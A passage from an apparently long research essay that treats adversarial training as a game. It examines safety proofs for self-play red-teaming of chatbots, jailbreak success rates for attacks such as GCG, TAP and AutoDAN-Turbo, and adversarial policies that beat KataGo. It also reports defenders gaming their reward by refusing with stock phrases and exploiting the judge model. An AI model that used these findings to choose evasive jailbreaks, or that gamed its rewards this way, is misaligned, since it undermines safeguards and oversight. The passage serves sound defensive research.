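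The worst attack on a linear classifier has a simple formula, so Balcan and colleagues could also train against it directly by putting the formula into the loss. They compared the two methods on artificial data with one robust feature, which was right 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust ones. Alternating training had an accuracy of 100% on unattacked inputs and 0% under attack, while direct training scored 70% on both. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was about 80% with direct training and about 20% with alternating training.

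On the handwritten digits, the two methods were about equally robust when the defender took a single small training step per round, but each additional step made alternating training worse. A developer who fits each patch as closely as possible to the latest attack may therefore do worse than one who updates a little at a time. These results cover only linear classifiers, and neural networks have no similar formula for the worst attack.

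### Danskin's theorem and tied attacks

Balcan and colleagues' equilibrium lies at a tie, since every shift of a zero-weight feature does equally well for the attacker. Ties are also where the usual justification for adversarial training goes wrong. It rests on a theorem that Danskin published in the 1960s, which describes how the worst-case loss responds to a small change in the model:

rate of change of the worst-case loss = largest rate of change among all the attacks that tie for worst

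The rates depend on which direction the developer moves the model's parameters. The theorem requires a compact set of attacks and a loss whose gradient varies continuously. When a single attack is worst, the worst-case loss has the same gradient as the loss on that attack, so a small enough step against this gradient lowers both.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* wrongly extends this conclusion to ties for the worst attack, in the corollary that Latorre and colleagues refuted. When attacks tie, another of the tied attacks may be getting worse. The condition that the worst attack must be unique is easy to miss. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also omits it, and that paper covers training against several types of attack at once, where ties are especially likely.

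Suppose a model has two settings, u and v, and two attack families with these success rates near u = v = 0:

Family 1: 0.5 + u + 2v

Family 2: 0.5 + u − 2v

Both attack families start with a success rate of 0.5. If a developer looks only at family 1 and steps against its gradient, for example to u = −0.01 and v = −0.02, family 1's rate falls to 0.45 but family 2's rises to 0.53, so the worst case rises too. Smaller steps don't solve the problem, since a step one tenth as long still raises the worst case to 0.503. The developer could have lowered the worst case to 0.45 by changing u alone, because both families have that success rate at u = −0.05 and v = 0.

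As an alternative, Latorre and colleagues propose finding several strong attacks for each input and combining their gradients into a step that works against all of them. In the example, the average of the two gradients points along u, the right direction.

Exact ties may be rare in neural networks, but near ties cause the same trouble once a step is long enough to change which attack is worst. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, a set of lecture slides by Cevher, one of the method's inventors, suggests that near ties are common. Searches for the worst change to an image, begun from different starting points, ended at clearly different changes with similarly high losses.

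It is less certain how much this matters in practice. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues' method improved robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But the standard method gave better results for networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, two common components, which they say current theory can't explain. They refuted a proof that standard adversarial training makes progress, but they didn't show that it fails to make progress.

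Lowering the worst-case loss may also do little for the attack success rate. A prediction is either right or wrong, so training replaces the error count with a smooth loss that is an upper bound on it. The defender can safely minimise this bound, but as Cevher points out, an attacker who maximises it may increase the loss without causing any errors, and the defender then trains against weak attacks. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, therefore give the two sides different objectives. Their attacker tries to make some wrong label score higher than the right one.

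### Guarantees without a fixed point

A developer can also drop the goal of reaching a stable model and aim for low regret. Regret is the developer's total loss over all rounds so far, minus the total loss of the single fixed model that would have done best against the same attacks. Some training methods keep the average regret per round close to zero in the long run, whatever attacks arrive. If the loss is convex, gradient descent with gradually shrinking steps is one of them. After T rounds its regret is at most

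1.5 × (steepest slope of the loss) × (width of the range of models) × √T

In the original game with A and B, the steepest slope is 0.5 and t ranges from 0 to 1, so the average regret is at most 0.75/√T. A model fixed at t = 0.5 would have held the attack success rate to 0.35 in every round. The average attack success rate against the developer is therefore at most 0.425 after 100 rounds and 0.3575 after 10,000, even if attackers play a best response every time. The settings may still never converge. Balcan and colleagues cite a 2018 proof that when both sides of a zero-sum game use certain low-regret methods, their moves can cycle forever even though their average payoffs converge.

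Low regret also leads to a form of performative stability. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that if a developer uses any low-regret method and then draws at random from all the models it produced, the mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no fixed model would do much better on the data that results from deploying the mixture. The theorem makes no assumption about how people respond, so it allows jumps. It also avoids the need to find a single stable model, which may not exist. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that finding one is PPAD-hard in general even when it does exist, so a fast method is unlikely.

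In the example where retraining alternated between 0 and 1, the predictions approach 1/2 if the model is retrained on all past data instead of only the latest. Starting from 0, the next predictions are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. A model fixed at exactly 1/2 isn't stable, because every outcome is then 0. But predictions drawn at random from the sequence produce zeros and ones in nearly equal numbers, and the best fixed prediction for such data is close to 1/2.

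Farina and Perdomo extend the result to responses that depend on every model released so far. This fits jailbreaks better than Perdomo and colleagues' original framework, since attackers remember what they learned from earlier versions. But a developer who used the mixture would have to keep old versions in service, including ones without the latest patches.

The regret guarantee covers only attacks the developer has faced. An attack family that nobody has used yet adds nothing to the regret, however well it would work. A family that succeeds 70% of the time against every model also adds nothing, because no fixed model would have done better. Regret is also a poor measure when a single success does serious harm. If a new jailbreak works once in 1,000 rounds before the developer blocks it, the average success rate rises by only 0.001.

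Even this guarantee is uncertain for neural networks, because the bounds for gradient descent require a convex loss and a neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights. Low regret would still yield a stable mixture under Farina and Perdomo's theorem, but the developer would first need a training method that achieves low regret on such a network.

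## Language models trained against an attacker, and the safety theorems behind them

Two recent theorems about chatbots state a much stronger guarantee than low regret, one that covers every prompt an attacker could send, including jailbreaks nobody has found yet. Both come from projects that train a chatbot against a language model that writes attacks. In Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, one network plays both sides, while *MAGIC* uses two separate networks.

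### A guarantee for every prompt

In Liu and colleagues' game, the attacker sends a prompt, the defender replies, and a reward model scores the exchange from −1 to 1. An unsafe reply scores −1, and a safe one scores 0 or more. Refusing scores 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. The defender's objective is a high average score, and the attacker's is a low one. Their Theorem 1 states that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every prompt is safe.

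The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some prompt gets an unsafe reply at equilibrium. An attacker who always sent that prompt would reduce the defender's average score to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the average score at equilibrium is also −1. But a defender who refused everything would score at least 0 against the same attacker, so the defender would gain by switching, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

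The proof does not require continuous success rates or a list of known attack families. It covers all possible prompts, including jailbreaks that have not yet been found. No attack works at such an equilibrium, so a change in which attack is best does no harm. If a trained model gives a harmful reply to even one prompt, and the reward model also rates that reply as harmful, the model was not at equilibrium.

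The proof assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, but chatbots usually sample their replies at random. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt P, and the defender's best reply is to refuse, which scores 0. To another prompt, Q, the defender would give an excellent reply, scoring 1, 60% of the time and a harmful one, scoring −1, 40% of the time. Q's average score is 0.2, which is worse for the attacker than 0, so the attacker has no reason to send it. The defender therefore never sees Q and has no reason to improve its replies to it. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though Q would produce a harmful reply 40% of the time.

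*MAGIC* points out that Theorem 1 guarantees safety only on average, and proposes a stricter concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium. The defender's strategy must be the best possible for every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. The theorem assumes that every prompt has a safe fallback, such as a refusal, that scores 0 or more, so the best available score is at least 0. If the defender sometimes gave a reply that scored below the best, it would lower its own average, so every reply it gives must have the best score and therefore be safe. In the example, the defender would have to give Q the excellent reply every time.

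This does guarantee that each response is safe, but the proof never uses the attacker. If every possible prompt has a safe reply, a defender that always gives the best-scoring reply is safe whether or not anyone attacks it. Most of the conclusion therefore follows from the definition of the equilibrium. A training run can't confirm that the defender meets that definition, because it tests the defender only on the prompts the attacker sends.

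### Four assumptions

Training might not have to reach the equilibrium exactly. At an approximate equilibrium with tolerance ε, the same two steps show that the average score on any prompt is at least −2ε. A defender that either refuses or gives a harmful reply would then give the harmful one in at most a fraction 2ε of cases. But the developer can't know ε without knowing how well the best possible attack would do, which is what the theorem is supposed to limit. Liu and colleagues stop after 200 training steps and note that the defender's replies to the trained attacker were almost always harmless by then. *MAGIC* pits attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other and, when the results level off, interprets this as an equilibrium. Neither test uses an attacker from outside the training run.

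The attacker is also far from able to send every possible prompt. In both projects, it is a language model that rewrites requests from a dataset. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 of their attacker's prompts into 35 known tactics, five tactics accounted for 99% of them. An attacker they trained against a fixed defender was less varied, using a single tactic 86% of the time. Sharing a Llama-3.1-8B network between attacker and defender also caused the attacker to refuse about a quarter of the attacks it was meant to write.

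The rewards narrow the attacker's choice further. The attacker loses points if a classifier labels the rewritten prompt as benign when the original request was harmful, or the reverse. This rule is meant to stop the attacker from changing the subject, but it also penalises disguising a harmful request well enough to fool the classifier.

Both theorems are about the reward model's scores, so the defender may give a harmful reply at equilibrium if the reward model rates it as safe. Liu and colleagues found that attack success rates also fell when different models did the judging, which suggests that their gains don't depend on one judge. But the method of judging can matter a lot. AdvGame, from Paulus and colleagues, normally asks the judge which of two replies is better. When the judge instead scored each reply separately, the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests,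 was 14.1% instead of 4.7%, even though the rewards logged during training looked better. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to exploit the judge.

These games define every refusal as safe, but refusing to tell someone how to treat an overdose can hurt them. Refusing can also let the defender win too easily. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) noticed that their defender kept refusing with replies that began "As an AI Language Model", because these earned higher rewards. They filtered out such replies using a list of stock phrases, but the defender found other ways to refuse. Developers therefore penalise unnecessary refusals, which makes the game different from the one the theorem describes.

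### When the defender may not refuse everything

Liu and colleagues address the change in Appendix B.1 by restricting both sides. Both must follow a set format. The defender must also not refuse benign requests, and the attacker must remain able to write benign prompts. They state that Theorem 1 applies "verbatim" to this restricted game, so that the defender is safe against every permitted attacker. They don't repeat the proof for this game, and the check that follows is not from their paper.

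The proof relies on the attacker being able to switch to always sending the same harmful prompt, and on the defender being able to switch to refusing everything. The restrictions rule out both changes, because the attacker would write no benign prompts and the defender would refuse benign requests.

The attacker's change is easy to replace. The new attacker sends the prompt that works whenever the task is to rewrite a harmful request, and handles benign requests as before. The new defender has to refuse every harmful prompt while still giving safe answers to benign ones. It does better on the harmful prompts and no worse on the rest, which restores the contradiction. But the repaired proof has to assume that a permitted defender can tell harmful prompts from benign ones however well the attacker disguises them. Any chatbot can refuse everything, but recognising every disguised request is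 most of what safety training is meant to achieve.

Without that assumption, the restricted game can have an unsafe equilibrium. Suppose a network can't distinguish a harmful prompt H from a benign prompt B, so it must either answer both or refuse both. The rules forbid refusing B, so it answers both and gives a harmful reply to H every time. If these are the attacker's only prompts and the attacker must send each half the time, neither side can improve by any permitted change, so this outcome is an equilibrium.

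In actual training, penalties replace these prohibitions, so refusing everything is possible again. *MAGIC* gives the defender 1 point for a harmless reply and takes away 1 for a harmful one, then adds or subtracts 0.5 depending on whether it was right to refuse. Refusing a benign request still scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the theorem's safe fallback exists. For H and B, the scores are:

| | Harmful prompt H | Benign prompt B |
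|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The best response to H is to refuse and the best response to B is to answer. A network that treats them alike can't do both, so the game has no subgame perfect equilibrium for that network. If a share h of these look-alike prompts is harmful, the average scores are

refuse both: 0.5 + h

answer both: 1.5 − 3h

The two are equal at h = 1/4. If 24% of prompts are harmful, the network does best to answer both prompts, so the attack on H always succeeds. If 26% are harmful, it does best to refuse both, and the attack never succeeds. The defender's best achievable score hardly changes between the two cases.

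### One network for every prompt

Existence would be easy to prove if the defender were a table with a separate entry for each prompt, because it could then improve one reply without affecting any other. Paulus and colleagues use such a table to argue that their game has exactly one equilibrium. Their training penalises each model for moving away from its original version, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. For each prompt there is then exactly one best distribution of replies:

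new probability of a reply ∝ its original probability × exp(score / β)

A similar formula gives the attacker's best distribution of prompts.

Because of the penalty, even this equilibrium isn't perfectly safe. With β = 0.1, the value in their experiments, training to equilibrium divides the odds of a reply that scores 1 point less than a refusal, relative to that refusal, by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the original model complied with a jailbreak 99% of the time and otherwise refused, the equilibrium model would still comply about 0.45% of the time. Self-RedTeam's training includes the same kind of penalty, but Theorem 1 leaves it out.

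The argument also assumes the defender has information it lacks. In the solution of Paulus and colleagues, the best reply depends on the original request and on whether it was harmful, but the defender receives only the rewritten prompt. If the same prompt could come from a harmful or a benign request, the best reply depends on how often the attacker uses that prompt for each.

A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that corrects one reply alters others. There are finitely many prompts and networks, so a mixed equilibrium still exists, but it may be unsafe, as with H and B.

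If the defender were a table and knew where each prompt came from, its best replies would be the same whatever the attacker sent. But a network's training prompts determine which mistakes it corrects, so the attacker matters more. Paulus and colleagues tested this by training a defender against an attacker that learned the output format but didn't learn to jailbreak. On ready-made jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, a large synthetic dataset, the attack success rate was 16.6%, compared with 8.5% when the attacker kept improving. *MAGIC* reports a more mixed result. On the same dataset, training against a frozen attacker led to a lower attack success rate, 12.7% instead of 19.8%. But that defender also refused more, complying with 81.2% of the harmless requests in a test of over-refusal, compared with 94.5% for the full method.

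### What the trained models could withstand

Liu and colleagues trained five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on 26,000 requests, half of them harmful. The attacker rewrote half of the requests, and the rest went to the defender unchanged. The three Qwen models improved on all nine measures of how they handle harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attacks that got a harmful reply fell from 86.4% to 48.9% on WildJailbreak's jailbreaks and from 27.8% to 16.1% on a set of stored HarmBench attacks. The classifier that provided the training reward also judged these replies.

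Much of the improvement came from safety training in general. The 7B model trained on fixed prompts instead, with the same extra examples of ordinary conversation, did slightly better than the self-play version on the HarmBench attacks (15.9%) and worse on WildJailbreak (56.6%).

Attacks that respond to the model were harder to stop. X-Teaming plans a conversation that leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns. The test used 50 harmful requests, ten plans per request and three turns per conversation, and GPT-4o judged the replies. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 88% to 62% on the 3B Qwen model, from 88% to 80% on the 7B model and from 76% to 66% on the 14B model.

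In Self-RedTeam's training game, the attacker sends only one prompt, so X-Teaming resembles a newly found family of attacks. AutoDAN does not, because it evolves a single readable prompt by combining and altering earlier ones, yet it still succeeded 45.2% of the time on the trained 3B model. Unless the judge used to score AutoDAN's attacks was much stricter than the reward model, this means training had not reached the equilibrium of Theorem 1.

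*MAGIC* first teaches its attacker 20 ways of rewriting a request, including role-play, persuasion, ciphers and translation. Attacker and defender then take turns training for 15 steps each. On one set of ready-made jailbreaks, the success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.5% to 2.3%, according to the same judge that provided the rewards. The defender did less well against attack methods that its training hadn't used. With GPT-4o as the judge, the success rates on HarmBench requests were:

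| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

TAP searches through a branching tree of rewordings. Both training methods made every attack less successful, but AutoDAN-Turbo remained the most successful throughout, and its success rate fell by the smallest proportion. A developer who looked only at GCG would greatly overestimate the improvement in the worst case.

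*MAGIC* also repeated the X-Teaming test, counting a request as a success if any of ten attempts worked. The success rate was 94.9% for the original model, 89.9% for Self-RedTeam and 85.4% for MAGIC. Single attempts against MAGIC worked 43.0% of the time. If every attempt had that same independent chance, at least one of the ten would work for 99.6% of requests rather than 85.4%, so the defender must be much better at resisting some requests than others.

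### Separate rewards for attacker and defender

AdvGame drops the zero-sum form so that the attacker can't win by making the defender reply with gibberish. The attacker gets a higher reward when the defender complies with a harmful request, or when it deflects a benign one by offering safe, related information instead of what the user asked for. A gibberish reply does neither, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

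Theorem 1 doesn't apply to this game, because its proof requires that anything that lowers the defender's score benefits the attacker. MAGIC's argument doesn't use the attacker's reward, so it would still apply, but only to a defender that gives the best reply to every prompt.

AdvGame's results were better than Self-RedTeam's, but the experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from dropping the zero-sum form. The version of AdvGame closest to Self-RedTeam uses separate rewards and separate networks but keeps numerical scores, while the full method learns from comparisons between replies. On Qwen2.5-7B, the stored HarmBench attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time against Self-RedTeam, 14.9% against the version with scores and 4.7% against the full method. On WildJailbreak, the rates were 41.1%, 22.3% and 8.5%, respectively.

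Paulus and colleagues also ran three attacks directly against each trained model:

| Model | Training | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% |
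| Llama 3.1-8B | AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% |

On Llama, TAP worked best of the three attacks before AdvGame's training, and GCG worked best afterwards. On Qwen, GCG worked best against the original model, but TAP did after Self-RedTeam's training. AdvGame's attacker writes only natural language, so the training left out GCG's gibberish strings, and GCG has the highest success rate against both AdvGame models, about 25%. Paulus and colleagues suggest stopping these strings with a separate filter for improbable text. AdvGame also made Llama less useful, reducing its compliance with benign requests that resemble jailbreaks from 98.8% to 69.9%.

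### Attack lists that grow

A network trained against only the latest attacker may forget how to handle earlier ones. Population methods avoid this by keeping old attackers and defenders. Ma and colleagues build on one such method, double oracle, which starts with a short list of options for each side. It solves the game restricted to those lists, finds each side's best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, adds these responses to the lists and repeats. When neither side can find a better response, the equilibrium of the restricted game is also an equilibrium of the full game.

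In the earlier game with models A and B, suppose the method starts with only model B and role-play. The developer's best response to role-play is A, so A is added to the developer's list. The developer now uses A, and the attacker responds with encoded requests, which are added to the attacker's list. The lists then contain the whole table, and the method stops at the game's value of 30%.

Suppose a translation attack also exists that succeeds 20% of the time against A and 80% against B. It would succeed 60% of the time against the developer's mixture of one third A and two thirds B. A search that tried every attack would find it, but a search that missed it would still stop at 30% and indicate that the attacker had nothing to gain.

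Policy-space response oracles extend double oracle to games with too many options to search completely. Each entry on a list is a trained policy, in this case a language model, and the "best response" is whatever further training produces. Ma and colleagues used this approach in their gamified red-teaming solver, with 3-billion-parameter models and three-turn conversations. In each round, they trained a new attacker against the mixture of existing defenders, then a new defender against the mixture of existing attackers. They also rewarded attackers for writing prompts that differed from other attackers' prompts.

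Ma and colleagues measured exploitability by adding up how much each side could gain by switching to its best response. For the developer's mixture and an even mix of role-play and encoded requests, exploitability would be 30 percentage points because of the translation attack, but the search that missed that attack would give a figure of zero. In the experiment, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 rounds, in units of the reward model's toxicity score. They interpret this as an approximate equilibrium, where attacks in the later turns succeeded about 10% of the time. An attack counted as successful if the reward model gave the reply a toxicity score above zero.

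They calculated exploitability from a table of results between the models in their two populations, so the figure covers only attackers they had already trained. An attacker outside the population could make the true figure higher but not lower. Their convergence theorem doesn't remove this limitation, because it assumes that each new response is nearly the best possible, with an error that shrinks to zero. The experiment instead used whatever response about 20,000 practice conversations produced.

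One of their comparisons shows that results against a limited set of attackers can be misleading. A defender trained against a single fixed attacker beat that attacker easily, with an average toxicity score of −9.65, where anything below zero is safe. The same defender averaged +7.43 against an attacker from the population. A stronger search might likewise find attacks that beat a defender that holds off the whole population. Self-play programs have a similar problem even in Go, where the rules determine every legal move.

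## Experiments in Go, where self-play should approach equilibrium

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White moves second and gets extra points to compensate, normally including a half point to prevent ties.

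### Why self-play should work in Go

Go meets the assumptions of the equilibrium argument much better than a conversation with a chatbot does. It is zero-sum, and an attack succeeds only if the attacker wins the game. On each turn, a player can only place a stone on a legal point or pass, so the attacker has no moves that the defender doesn't know about. The superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier position, ensures that every game ends.

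Go also has an equilibrium in fixed strategies, because both players see the whole board. With unlimited computing power, someone could find a perfect strategy by working backwards from the final positions and marking each earlier one as a win for Black or White. If the players draw colours at random, neither has an advantage, so the value of the game is a 50% win rate, and a perfect player would win at least half the time against any opponent.

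Nobody can do this calculation for the full board, which has about 10^172 possible positions, so Go programs learn by playing against themselves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and KataGo uses the network to search through possible continuations before each move. Training teaches the network to imitate the results of this search and to predict the winner, so each round should make the program a little stronger.

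There were good reasons to expect self-play to make KataGo close to unexploitable. Wang and colleagues cite proofs that idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium. Self-play can cycle between strategies in games like rock-paper-scissors, but they also cite a 2020 paper which argues that such cycles matter less in games like Go as players improve, and KataGo was already far better than any human.

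### Search visits and frozen victims

KataGo's number of visits is the number of positions it explores before a move. More visits make it stronger but slower. With one visit, it relies on its network's initial output and is competitive with top professionals. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than any human.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. The adversary could run the victim's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It learned only from its own moves and used the victim's network to predict replies when it looked ahead. It started with random weights and faced weaker versions of KataGo first, because it would otherwise have lost every game.

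Freezing the victim lets the attacker move second in a Stackelberg game. This wouldn't hurt a perfect Go player, because it makes no random choices that an opponent could discover. If a frozen program loses more than half its games to some opponent, with colours assigned at random, it isn't playing an equilibrium strategy.

### The cyclic attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. When Wang and colleagues added a hard-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing when that could change the result, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

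They repeated the training against the version with the rule and found a different weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. With the passing rule removed, it won 973 of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits and 36 of 50 at 10 million visits. Searching 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. A win rate of 97.3% against a game value of 50% implies an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points.

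The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, so rock-paper-scissors cycles still occur at superhuman strength.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. KataGo's developer lightvector wrote in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that most of the early improvement was in positions close to the final capture, and that the network would take longer to improve in earlier positions. By May 2023, according to the project website *Adversarial policies in Go*, the original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against the new network without search, and none of 50 when the network used 32 visits of search.

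Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the patched networks. It recovered to a 47% win rate over 400 games at 4,096 visits and won 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still used the cyclic attack, slightly modified.

### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against newly trained adversaries. It measured compute in GPU-days, each equal to one day of work on an Nvidia V100 chip.

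The first defence was KataGo's own training on attack positions. After a year of it, the December 2023 network had used 33,482 GPU-days in total, and it still lost to two new adversaries. One used another version of the cyclic attack. The other used the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. Superko then forbids the recapture KataGo needs to come out even, so a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate dropped sharply above about 1,000 visits. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the study, KataGo's developer explained that the same shape is common in ordinary games, where superko almost never affects it. The network's predictions didn't change when he changed the superko rule.

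KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks in February 2024, and by May this seemed to have worked. The cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 visits.

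The second defence was a nine-round arms race that started from the undefended 2022 network. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained the victim on self-play and games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. The final victim was slightly weaker at ordinary Go but still superhuman, and it beat all the earlier adversaries. The ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

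Training continued to use data from every earlier round, and each victim remained good at beating the old adversaries. But the next adversary always found an attack that the earlier rounds had not included. This differs from the endless cycling in the non-convergence proofs, where each update undoes the last.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary without access to any of the intermediate victims. They started it from an early version of the original adversary that hadn't yet learned the cyclic attack, and trained it with less than 5% of the final victim's training compute. It won 81% of games against the final victim at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. It also learned a cyclic attack, but an unusual one that leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture.

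The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play until it played at about the level of a top professional. The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training, and 78% at 65,536 visits after further training.

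The transformer's mistakes could depend on a single stone. In one position on an 11-by-11 board, Black was winning, but the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning at 512 visits. When Tseng and colleagues changed one stone to break the ring, Black was still winning, and the transformer's estimate for White fell to 2%.

The table gives the results of the main attacks. The compute figures include the training of any earlier adversary that an attack started from.

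| Victim | Attack | Attack's compute, as a share of the victim's | Attacker's win rate (visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% (4,096) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 13% | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 13% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 9% | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
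| Nine-round victim | Ninth adversary | 26% | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| Nine-round victim | Separate adversary | 5% | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

The last compute figure is high because the transformer had little training, only 563 GPU-days. Adapting the existing adversary to it took 409.

Transformers may still help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer blocks defended better against the cyclic adversary than a purely convolutional one. Tseng and colleagues note that this network remained vulnerable to some cyclic positions. KataGo announced its first official release with transformer models in July 2026 and began moving self-play to them in late August, because they are stronger and more efficient. The announcements include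 no results against cyclic attacks. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so the current program may be more or less vulnerable than their win rates suggest.

### One family or many

Most of these attacks look to a human like the same trick, with changes to the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can defend against all of these versions almost every time, usually by capturing the inner group before the ring is in danger. KataGo trained on many examples of the trick and still lost to new versions of it.

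KataGo's developer gave a plausible reason in his comment on *Beyond the Board*. Fights involving rings differ in many ways, such as how many empty points each group touches and whether the inner group can survive, so the number of combinations is enormous. The same is true of ordinary fights, but self-play produces plenty of those. It produces few rings, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well to them. This leaves gaps in what the network learns about rings, and an adversary that finds one doesn't need to find the others.

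This suggests that defences generalise unevenly more than it suggests an endless supply of new families of attack. The experiments found three families: passing, cyclic and gift attacks. That count is weak evidence of how many others exist, because most of the adversaries began as copies of one that already used the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues started only two from the earlier version, which did not use it. One of those found the gift attack, and the other found the cyclic attack independently.

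These weaknesses existed before the patches. The larger-ring adversary was trained against the May 2024 network, but it also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the adversary trained against that earlier network won 27%. In the nine-round experiment too, an adversary that could beat the latest victim could also beat the earlier ones. The gift attack is harder to classify. Its adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even at four visits, yet KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudge the same positions. The adversary may have failed because it was tuned too closely to the network it was trained against, not because the 2022 network lacked the weakness.

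How the defender describes the attacks matters for the equilibrium argument. If "cyclic attack" is one column in the table of success rates, its entry should be the rate for the best version, and the best version found so far gives only a lower limit on that rate. The passing rule worked better against its target because it covered every version of the trick, and nobody has written a comparable rule for rings.

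### Whether attacks became costlier

*Beyond the Board* reports that the new attacks took more compute to find than an attack on an undefended KataGo. The best evidence comes from the nine-round victim. The original adversary had quickly begun to succeed at high visit counts too, but two adversaries trained separately against the nine-round victim stalled at success rates of 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits. The ninth adversary did much better, but needed 26% as much compute as the victim. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that with far more training of this kind, attacking KataGo would take too much compute to be practical.

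The trend is less clear for KataGo's own networks. Adapting an existing adversary to the December 2023 network took 1,098 GPU-days. Adapting the same adversary to the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days and gave a higher win rate, although KataGo had trained on more attack positions by then. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier run was slow because of its training schedule and because it happened to find a narrow version of the attack. The compute used in a single run is therefore an unreliable measure of robustness.

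A stalled attack isn't strong evidence of robustness either. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts, although KataGo had not changed. The adversary that stalled at 4% faced the same network that the ninth adversary beat 42% of the time with 16 times as many visits. Self-play between language models may likewise level off only because the attacker is stuck.

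Blocking a known attack took much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and that the main obstacle is the compute needed to find them. A developer has to run that search as well as train the defence, while an attacker needs only one attack that the developer missed.

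### The equilibrium that self-play missed

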